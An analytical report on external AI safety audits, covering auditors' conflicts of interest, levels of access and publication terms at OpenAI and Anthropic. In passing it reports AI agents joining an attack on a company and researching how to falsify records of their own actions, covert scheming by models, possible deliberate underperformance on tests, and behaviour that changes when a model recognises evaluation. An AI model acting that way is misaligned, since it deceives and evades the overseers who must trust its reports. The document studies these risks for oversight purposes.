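An auditor can depend financially on access to a developer's models even if the developer never pays it. For example, a hypothetical nonprofit raises $10 million a year, including $4 million from donors who give so that it can examine unreleased models at four developers. If one developer stopped cooperating, about $1 million a year would be at risk. That developer therefore still controls part of V, the value to the auditor of future work with the developer, as described in the last section.

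Auditors also have non-financial reasons to preserve their access to developers' systems. Researchers may have joined a nonprofit auditor to study the most advanced systems, and they may leave if they can't. The nonprofit's public influence depends on knowing things that other researchers don't. Even an auditor who cares only about safety might soften a minor criticism to keep the access needed to discover a major problem later.

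Wijk and colleagues are unusually candid about this last motive. They wrote that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they still stand by their main claims and conclusions about the incident.

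This is good evidence that a tie can affect an auditor's conduct even when no fee is involved, because the people affected reported it themselves. It is much less clear how much difference the tie made, since nobody outside the process can compare the published report with the one the auditors would have written if they never needed OpenAI's cooperation again.

The report was unflattering. It described about 700 agents taking part in an attack on another company, and agents researching how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR has criticised Anthropic too, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR would not have published that conclusion if it simply wanted to please the companies it examines.

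These findings make it unlikely that METR suppresses bad news altogether. They are less informative about the close decisions that Wijk and colleagues identified, such as whether to call a weakness "serious" or "notable". Some criticism may also be useful to a developer. A review that finds a weak argument in a report on very low risks does less commercial harm than one that finds a product too dangerous to sell.

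A developer's influence over an assessor may be strongest when it has promised more access later. Two of OpenAI's assessors, METR and Transluce, began their work in this position. OpenAI and METR had agreed in outline on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but had not settled its scope. Transluce's first assessment was due to take six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intended to continue for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would get access to more models and to information about release decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the work as a possible first step to something better. Starting small is sensible when two organisations have not yet worked together closely, but it means that the assessor submits its first findings while the developer is deciding how much to show it next.

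Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations. A legal right of access would greatly weaken this tie. In Gujarat, a central fund could take over the plants' payments because the money could come from any source. Only the developers can supply their unreleased models, so the law would have to require them to give access.

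### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded assessor, has ties nearly opposite to METR's. It is a very large consulting firm with many clients, so it could survive without access to Anthropic's models far more easily than METR could. But Anthropic pays directly for the assessment, and the two companies also do business together.

Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the assessment of Anthropic's models. Using separate staff to assess the models and promote Anthropic's tools may help, but Accenture makes money from both.

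Suppose, using invented figures, that the assessment is worth $10 million a year to Accenture and the joint business earns it $100 million. Even if the assessors were willing to give up the $10 million, colleagues whose bonuses depend on the $100 million could pressure them. A bad finding might also reduce sales directly, because customers would be less likely to buy tools that Accenture itself had called unsafe. The real amounts may be much smaller compared with Accenture's total revenue, a point Andersen's chief executive also made about Enron.

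Anthropic acknowledges that the field has not settled its standards for funding, access and reporting. It has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own costs. When NPR asked about the potential conflict of interest, Accenture referred it to press releases that did not mention the issue, and Anthropic did not respond. METR's conflicts are easier to assess than Accenture's partly because METR has described them, so its longer list of disclosures does not show that it is the more compromised auditor.

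Accenture appears not to meet the September open letter's condition that assessors have no other significant business with the developer, unless the joint business group is too small to count as significant. METR appears to meet all of the letter's conditions, but none of them addresses its need for access.

The people behind the letter had interests too. Tom's Guide describes them as a group of evaluators, and a rule against other business would exclude large consultancies that might compete with specialist evaluators for the same work. Their interest does not make the rule wrong, and Congress adopted a similar one for accountants after Enron.

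### Auditors who help build the product

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, has a closer relationship with OpenAI than the word "assessor" suggests. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve the models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

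An engineer who finds a fault in an OpenAI model during training and helps fix it may prevent more harm than an auditor who writes about it afterwards. But the same engineer is badly placed to judge whether the finished model is safe, because they would partly be judging their own repair.

According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence, or at least expect the company to be worth more without OpenAI. The tie remains, though, because OpenAI could make another offer. A founder who owned 10% of the company would get $500 million from a $5 billion sale, far more than any assessment fee.

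Goodfire also has a link to OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, which took part in Goodfire's 2025 funding round. That stake could push in the other direction, since Anthropic might gain from an unflattering report on OpenAI. Opposite biases do not reliably cancel out, and a reader could not tell which was stronger, so it would be better to disclose both ties.

Apollo has also helped with OpenAI's research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) presented their joint work on scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals while secretly pursuing others. The two organisations built tests for this behaviour and tried a training method to reduce it. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%, but serious failures still occurred in rare cases.

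In the new assessment, six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Two of the claims they will assess are that strong tests do not provoke this behaviour and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If OpenAI still relies on tests or methods from the joint project, Apollo will be reviewing some of its own work. Apollo also probably knows more about those tests' weaknesses than anyone outside OpenAI. One remedy would be for a different organisation to check only the parts that Apollo helped create.

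METR has a milder form of the same problem. It prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many developers' safety frameworks grew out of that idea. METR would find it awkward to conclude that the approach itself was mistaken, but it can still conclude that a company has applied it badly, as its review of Anthropic's report illustrates.

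### Friends, former colleagues and shares

METR has personal ties to AI companies, including among people who worked directly on one of its evaluations. It also shares its research centre, Constellation, with some of the companies' staff. METR said it had recently adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs the skills an assessment needs against possible bias. It has publicly committed to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

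Friendships can influence people who would never accept a bribe. An auditor who has lunch with a developer's safety researchers may come to trust them and describe a failure as an understandable mistake. But the same researchers may also tell the auditor which internal test results deserve a closer look.

Contact with auditors can also be risky for a developer's staff. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of improper information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may have been justified, but they still give the remaining staff a new reason to be cautious when an assessor asks them a question.

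Career moves create similar ties, whether an assessor comes from a developer or later goes to work for one. Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, so he knew from the inside how a developer makes decisions. When AVERI audited Google DeepMind, he was examining a competitor of his former employer. An assessor who hopes to join a developer may be a greater worry than one who has already left, because the developer can reward a lenient report with a job, and disclosing past employers would not reveal this incentive.

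Shares are easier to deal with, because they have a price and the holder can sell them or stand aside from the audit. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. If an expert left a developer with shares worth $3 million, and a bad report would lower the share price by 5%, the report would cost them $150,000, which could easily exceed their fee. Shares in private companies may be hard to sell, so standing aside will sometimes be the only practical solution.

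### The FrontierMath episode

An earlier dispute concerned a tie that came to light late. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved only about 2%. Epoch did not disclose until that day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions.

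Epoch said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders could not check this. Epoch admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

There was no proof that OpenAI had misused the problems, but readers had to take both organisations' word that it hadn't, which made the result less convincing than it would have been a month earlier. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI later released publicly, it scored about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different version of the model in its own test. Epoch published the lower score, so OpenAI's money evidently did not stop it from reporting an inconvenient result.

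Epoch AI set aside some problems and withheld their solutions from OpenAI, which addressed the risk of memorised answers better than a verbal promise could. It also publishes its donors in *Funders*, which lists gifts of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The list might not reveal a developer that commissioned a test, because a commission is a purchase and not a gift.

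FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and nobody relied on it to decide whether o3 was safe. An undisclosed payment would do more damage in a safety audit, where the developer may be asking the public to accept a risk on the auditor's word.

### Which ties should rules forbid?

In their January 2026 proposal for auditing AI developers, Brundage and colleagues borrow several safeguards from older professions. Auditors would keep registers of their conflicts of interest. People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period before auditing their old employer. Auditors would also face limits on the other services they could sell to a company they audited, and on how much of their revenue could come from one client.

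The last two limits would affect different auditors. A large consultancy can meet a revenue limit because AI work is a small part of its business, but it is likely to sell other services to developers. A specialist is less likely to sell other services, but it may have only a few clients. If no client could provide more than 15% of its revenue, it would need at least seven clients, and there may not be seven companies that train the most advanced models. Together, the two limits could exclude Accenture because of its joint business and a specialist that charges fees because it has too few clients.

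Donations would help a specialist meet the revenue limit, and so would work for governments or companies in other industries. Regulators could also phase the limit in as the field grew. METR would already meet it because developers pay it nothing, although they give it free usage and access. To measure dependence properly, the limit would have to count these too. Free usage is easy to value at the price other customers pay, but access is harder to value because it has no market price.

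The usual objection to strict independence rules is that almost everyone qualified to audit a developer has some tie to one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The forum's member developers would benefit from lenient rules, but independent experts agree that qualified auditors are scarce.

The strength of this reply depends on how many audits each person's ties would rule them out of. Suppose 40 people can run a difficult biological test, and 30 of them have worked for a developer, own shares in one or have a partner who works at one. Excluding everyone with a tie would leave 10. If each of the 30 is tied to only one of five developers, and the ties are evenly spread, excluding people only from audits of the developer they are tied to would leave 34 for each audit. Real ties overlap, so the number would be lower, but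 still much higher than under a ban on all ties.

The scarcity of experts also justifies some ties much better than others. An expert may have learned the subject in a past job, which can't be undone. But Accenture does not need to promote Anthropic's tools to know how to test them, and an auditor with tens of millions of dollars in donations does not need free credits. Rules could forbid ties like these without losing expertise, as long as auditors would rather give up the other business than the audit. A consultancy that earns more from promoting a developer's products than from assessing them might give up the audit instead.

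## How much must an auditor be able to see?

An auditor with no ties to Larkfield would still have missed the score of 53 from January, because the contract gave it a chat window and no internal records. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim it is checking. An auditor can find out whether a model answers dangerous questions by asking it some, but checking whether training encouraged the model to deceive people requires records that only the company has.

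### Six levels of access

The public interface is the chat window or software connection that ordinary customers use. An auditor using it can check whether the finished product refuses to help with a pathogen, but cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on how quickly customers can send questions may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. If 300 attempts produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or 10,000 dangerous answers in a million similar requests.

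Some developers also supply a version without safeguards, which rarely refuses a request and has no filters. Testing it shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and comparing it with the normal version shows how much the safeguards achieve. The auditor has to trust that the two versions are otherwise the same and that the developer will not change the model after the test. When ARC tested GPT-4, for example, it did not test the final version.

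Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some of it from customers. An auditor who can read the reasoning has a better chance of telling whether a model was unable to answer, refused, or deliberately did badly. Larkfield's model may have got 54 questions wrong because it did not know the answers, or because it treated some of them as dangerous and held back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which each participating developer let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. Even then, the auditor must trust that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

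An auditor with access to a model's internals depends less on what the model writes. A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next word. An auditor who can read those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer instead of repeating the question until the answer appears. The auditor may also be able to examine the activity inside the model, or train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Charnock and colleagues call access limited to questions and answers "black-box", a limited view of the internals "grey-box", and full access, including further training, "white-box". But an auditor with white-box access to a finished model must still trust the developer's account of how it trained the model and how its staff use it.

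An auditor can use training data and logs to find out which behaviour the training rewarded and what the model did when the company's own staff used it. The auditor needs these records to check a claim such as "this model has never tried to switch off our monitoring". The result can depend on who selects the records. Suppose 50 of Larkfield's 10,000 records show serious misbehaviour. If Larkfield picks 1,000 for the auditor, it can leave out all 50. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them on average, with a roughly 0.5% chance of containing none. Even then, the auditor would have to trust that Larkfield kept complete records.

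With access to staff and internal documents, an auditor can check claims about the company itself, such as whether managers followed the safety framework or whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Larkfield's auditor would have seen the score of 53 in a document. Employees can also mention things an outsider would not think to ask about. They "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The auditor must still trust that people are speaking frankly and that important decisions were written down.

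An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. For example, it could use documents and interviews to check whether Larkfield followed its framework, without querying the model.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. An AAL-3 auditor makes even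 fewer assumptions and covers more. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

Suppose Larkfield tells its auditor that the model under test is the one it plans to sell. An AAL-1 auditor might accept this and say so in the report. An AAL-4 auditor would have to verify this independently, along with everything else its conclusion depended on. Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so for now every audit depends partly on the developer's honesty.

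Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who might get more work if developers adopted the higher levels. But the scale would require auditors to disclose how much they had not checked, which is useful to readers whatever the auditors' motives.

### Why limited access favours the developer

In the hypothetical group of 1,000 models, when audits flagged 70% of the unsafe ones, a model with a clean report had a 7.7% chance of being unsafe. If narrower access meant that auditors flagged only 30% of the unsafe models, that chance would rise to 16.3%, not far below the 20% chance without any audit. The number of unsafe models with clean reports would rise from 60 to 140.

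Both audits could produce the same sentence, "We found no evidence of dangerous capabilities." A reader who mistook the narrow audit for the thorough one would underestimate the risk by about half. The auditor could be honest and describe its methods in an appendix, but a customer or journalist may read only that sentence.

Limited access can also lead to mistakes that hurt the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors with more time and context are less likely to overestimate what a model can do. But a developer that receives a false alarm has a strong incentive to open more records to correct it. If the auditor misses a real problem, the developer may not know, and if it does know, correcting the mistake could prevent a launch. Errors against the developer are therefore more likely to be found and corrected than errors in its favour.

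Asking more questions may not help if a model recognises that it is being tested, because its answers then show how it behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves in real work. Apollo's joint research with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A model's written reasoning sometimes, but not necessarily, reveals that it has recognised a test. Records of the model's real work inside the company avoid much of this problem because nobody set up the work as a test. When test results mean very little, an auditor can also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

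Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. The other two are that a model may cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo earns money from evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion. GovAI, a research institute, makes much the same case in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

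### Time and the AEF-1 standard

A developer can also limit an audit by allowing too little time. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than agreed and far fewer than the 20 that AEF-1 describes as often necessary.

If an evaluator needs two days to set up its tests, shortening the evaluation from five days to four cuts testing time by a third, from three days to two. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators use longer periods to design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. Evaluators have had short deadlines at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

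A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. Some evaluations need fewer than 20 days, especially if the model is a minor update, but SecureBio was examining a new flagship model.

AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". How much access is sufficient therefore depends on the question. A chat window could be enough to study refusals but nearly useless for studying training. Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an auditor can both accept the standard and still disagree about what it requires.

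The standard also gives evaluators a common way to disclose the conditions they worked under. The nonprofit Transluce promised in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to use it for this in its final report. With such disclosure, a reader could see, for example, that an auditor had four days and no internal records, even if the developer had refused to provide more.

### Six days at OpenAI

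METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had much deeper access when they investigated the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity, including the raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that this set an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

But OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. At a security conference, the company described related activity that began in May and a breach of its own systems that continued after 13 July. Under the agreement, the investigators could not examine any of this.

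The agreement also limited the investigators to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company had investigated it properly and planned adequate repairs. OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, but the investigators did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. As a result, the public could learn a lot about what the agents did but much less about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

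The three investigators initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, Mother Jones reported. If all three had spent eight hours reading each day, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

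These tools helped the investigators search far more material than they could have read. When an AI agent found something important, a person could check it against the original transcript, but the investigators might never know if the agent missed something. Their positive findings are therefore more reliable than any impression that the transcripts contained nothing else important.

### The scope of OpenAI's pilot

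OpenAI's next arrangement gave outsiders more time. On 16 November 2026, the company announced the first phase of its embedded assessment programme. The table draws on that announcement and the assessors' disclosures. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Assessor | Question | Duration | Material | Contact with staff |
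|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Four months | Selected models, including versions from during training; relevant code and data; records of rewards, reasoning and monitoring | Employees OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Unspecified | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Unspecified |
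| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | What do models' internal workings reveal about problems during training? | Unspecified | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience |

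Transluce also disclosed that it is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI is covering its computing costs and providing equipment.

Apollo and METR get far more than chat access to OpenAI's models. Apollo can send questions to versions of a model from different points in its training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which could show when a behaviour first appeared. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run it is examining. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope was narrower.

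GovAI recommended in September that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: model alignment, monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the permissions and security controls that restrict those agents. The first phase concentrates on alignment. Apollo will examine some of OpenAI's monitoring, and METR may examine more in its second assessment, but none of the four is assigned to check agents' permissions.

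None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules either. In thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz considers such checks the main function of an embedded evaluator. The conflict of interest is also most direct here, because the people who decide whether to follow the rules work for the company that would benefit from ignoring them.

### Was this employee-like access?

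NPR reported that many AI safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Von Arx complained that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other at work. Those messages might show that a team had worried about a problem months before it appeared in an official document.

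The rules on staff contact could also discourage employees from raising concerns. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report a problem privately would have to accept that the company would find out.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

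Both sides could be right about the facts, because "employee-like" is vague. Many employees cannot see everything in their company. An OpenAI accountant, for example, presumably cannot open its training records. METR's comparison is more useful. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions typically has.

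The pilot does not meet even that narrower definition. An employee investigating deception could normally message a colleague without asking the company for approval. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is stronger evidence than an outsider's criticism, because Transluce negotiated the terms and had a reason to present them favourably.

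The lack of established standards is a fair reason to start cautiously, but a less convincing one for falling short of a promise that Altman made without waiting for standards. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, recalled external auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asking his colleagues why the negotiations were necessary.

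### The dispute in December

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly accused OpenAI of treating "one part of one model's training" as Apollo's whole assignment. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) identified that part as reinforcement learning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

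Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) explains why the scope of an auditor's access matters. Apollo wants developers to be able to support four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not find a tendency to do so, that models never attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Records from one training run could provide good evidence about the first claim for one model, but they could not establish that no model had misbehaved while OpenAI's staff used it for ordinary work.

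The pilot has two stages, and OpenAI had published details of Apollo's access for the first, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chen's description of a limited start would be fair if OpenAI shares the records of tests and internal use with Apollo at the second stage. But if Apollo never sees more than the training run, it will have the evidence for only a small part of its task.

Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much access OpenAI will allow. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be honest, but the public would know little more about OpenAI's models than before. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had listed poor access and scarce resources among the things that could make such assessments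 ineffective.

### Security, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. An auditor, or someone who stole the model, could use a version without safeguards in an attack. Details of safety filters could show people how to avoid them. Trade secrets can also leak indirectly. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may be able to work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to different words.

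AI companies also worry that evaluators could take confidential information to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator could do this unintentionally. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who learned a useful training method at one company could not forget it while working with the other. Using different staff for each developer would reduce this risk, but METR would need more experts.

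Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries could deal with most of these problems. Developers can give auditors temporary accounts, restrict each auditor to the files they need, and log every file they open. Auditors can read the most sensitive documents in a secure room on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement.

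METR and Redwood worked under similar precautions between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when they tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. The researchers still found several new weaknesses, which suggests that strict security need not prevent a useful investigation. GovAI argues that embedded assessments can offer deeper access than outside testing, under stronger security controls.

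These precautions can weaken an auditor's independence, though. If auditors work on a developer's computers, the developer may be able to see which records interest them. Employees may also be less frank when a colleague escorts the auditor. A developer could reduce both problems by letting someone outside the audited team hold the computer logs and by allowing private interviews.

Technology may eventually make some restrictions unnecessary. An auditor could run an approved test on a model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, without being able to copy the model. Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale.

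Staged access is already practical. An auditor can begin with less sensitive material and ask for more when it finds something that needs explaining. Transluce's agreement allows this, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce has also promised to report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so a refusal would at least have some consequence for the company.

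Supervising auditors takes staff time, and the employees who understand a training run best are often those the company can least spare. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Audits would still take staff time, but a developer that spends months training a model can plan for an audit as it plans for its own tests.

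Security concerns are a better reason to control how auditors handle information than to exclude whole subjects from an audit. OpenAI could have shown METR and Redwood its records from May under the same precautions as its records from July. That would have taken both sides more time, but it need not have exposed the company to a different kind of leak.

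## Who decides what the public learns from an audit?

If Larkfield's auditor had found the January score of 53, Larkfield's customers might still never have heard of it. Auditors usually sign a contract that gives the developer some control over what the auditor publishes. A developer can therefore show an auditor almost everything and keep most of it out of the report.

### From a private report to free publication

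Audit terms range from letting only the developer read the auditor's report to letting the auditor publish whatever it likes. Larkfield's auditor recorded a score of 51, one point above the threshold for stronger safeguards. The table shows what the public would learn about that score under five sets of terms.

| Terms | What Larkfield's customers would learn | A real arrangement close to this |
|---|---|---|
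| Private report | Nothing, perhaps not even that an audit took place | The full report METR and Redwood gave OpenAI on its monitoring system |
| Developer's summary | Outside results were "broadly consistent" with Larkfield's own | Summaries of outside tests in OpenAI's system cards |
| Publication after approval | The score, if Larkfield agrees | OpenAI's 2025 contracts with outside testers |
| Publication with declared redactions | The auditor thinks the model needs stronger safeguards, and Larkfield removed the score | METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic |
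| Free publication | The score and how the auditor obtained it | METR's tests of DeepSeek's released models, without the company's involvement |

Real contracts can mix these terms. Reuters reported that after METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details from the summary, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

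The contract terms OpenAI published in November 2025 require outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information under these terms includes unreleased models, their outputs, the tester's results and the contract terms. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cites reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that came out after such a review. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval.

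A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot use it on the date the tester wants to publish. If an audit persuaded OpenAI to cancel a launch, the model would stay unreleased and the findings would stay confidential unless OpenAI agreed to publish them. The public would therefore hear least about the most effective audits. One of the printed clauses ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

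OpenAI's principles of September 2026 are less restrictive than requiring assessors to get a developer's approval before publishing. According to *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026), developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions, which an assessor could in principle refuse. Time for repairs makes sense if the finding is a security hole that an attacker could use the next day. Without a deadline, though, a repair period can work like a veto. Larkfield needs two months to build stronger safeguards, so its model would have been on sale from 1 March until May before anyone outside learned of the score.

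Anthropic has three tiers of terms for evaluators, which Reuters described in October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR's six embedded employees are in the third tier and have similar publication rights but much deeper access.

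The evaluators who see the least also have the least freedom to publish. If Anthropic worried only about leaks, it would make more sense to give these evaluators the most freedom, because they have the fewest secrets to reveal. Anthropic may instead grant more access and more freedom to publish as it gets to know an evaluator. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review SecureBio is now writing. That gives SecureBio a reason to use the review to make a good impression on Anthropic.

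METR can publish freely when it works without the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to several such evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. No company had to approve these evaluations, but METR had to wait until the models were public and had no help from their developers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, the same day as its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The project was not part of the embedded programme, and Anthropic had begun planning it with METR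 earlier in the year.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's long list of the data it saw. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. It also covers how many people worked on what, how much code they produced and how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents. METR interviewed about 15 key employees as well, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR.

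In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

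The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of Anthropic's models. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica noted that other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7 for the acceleration. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

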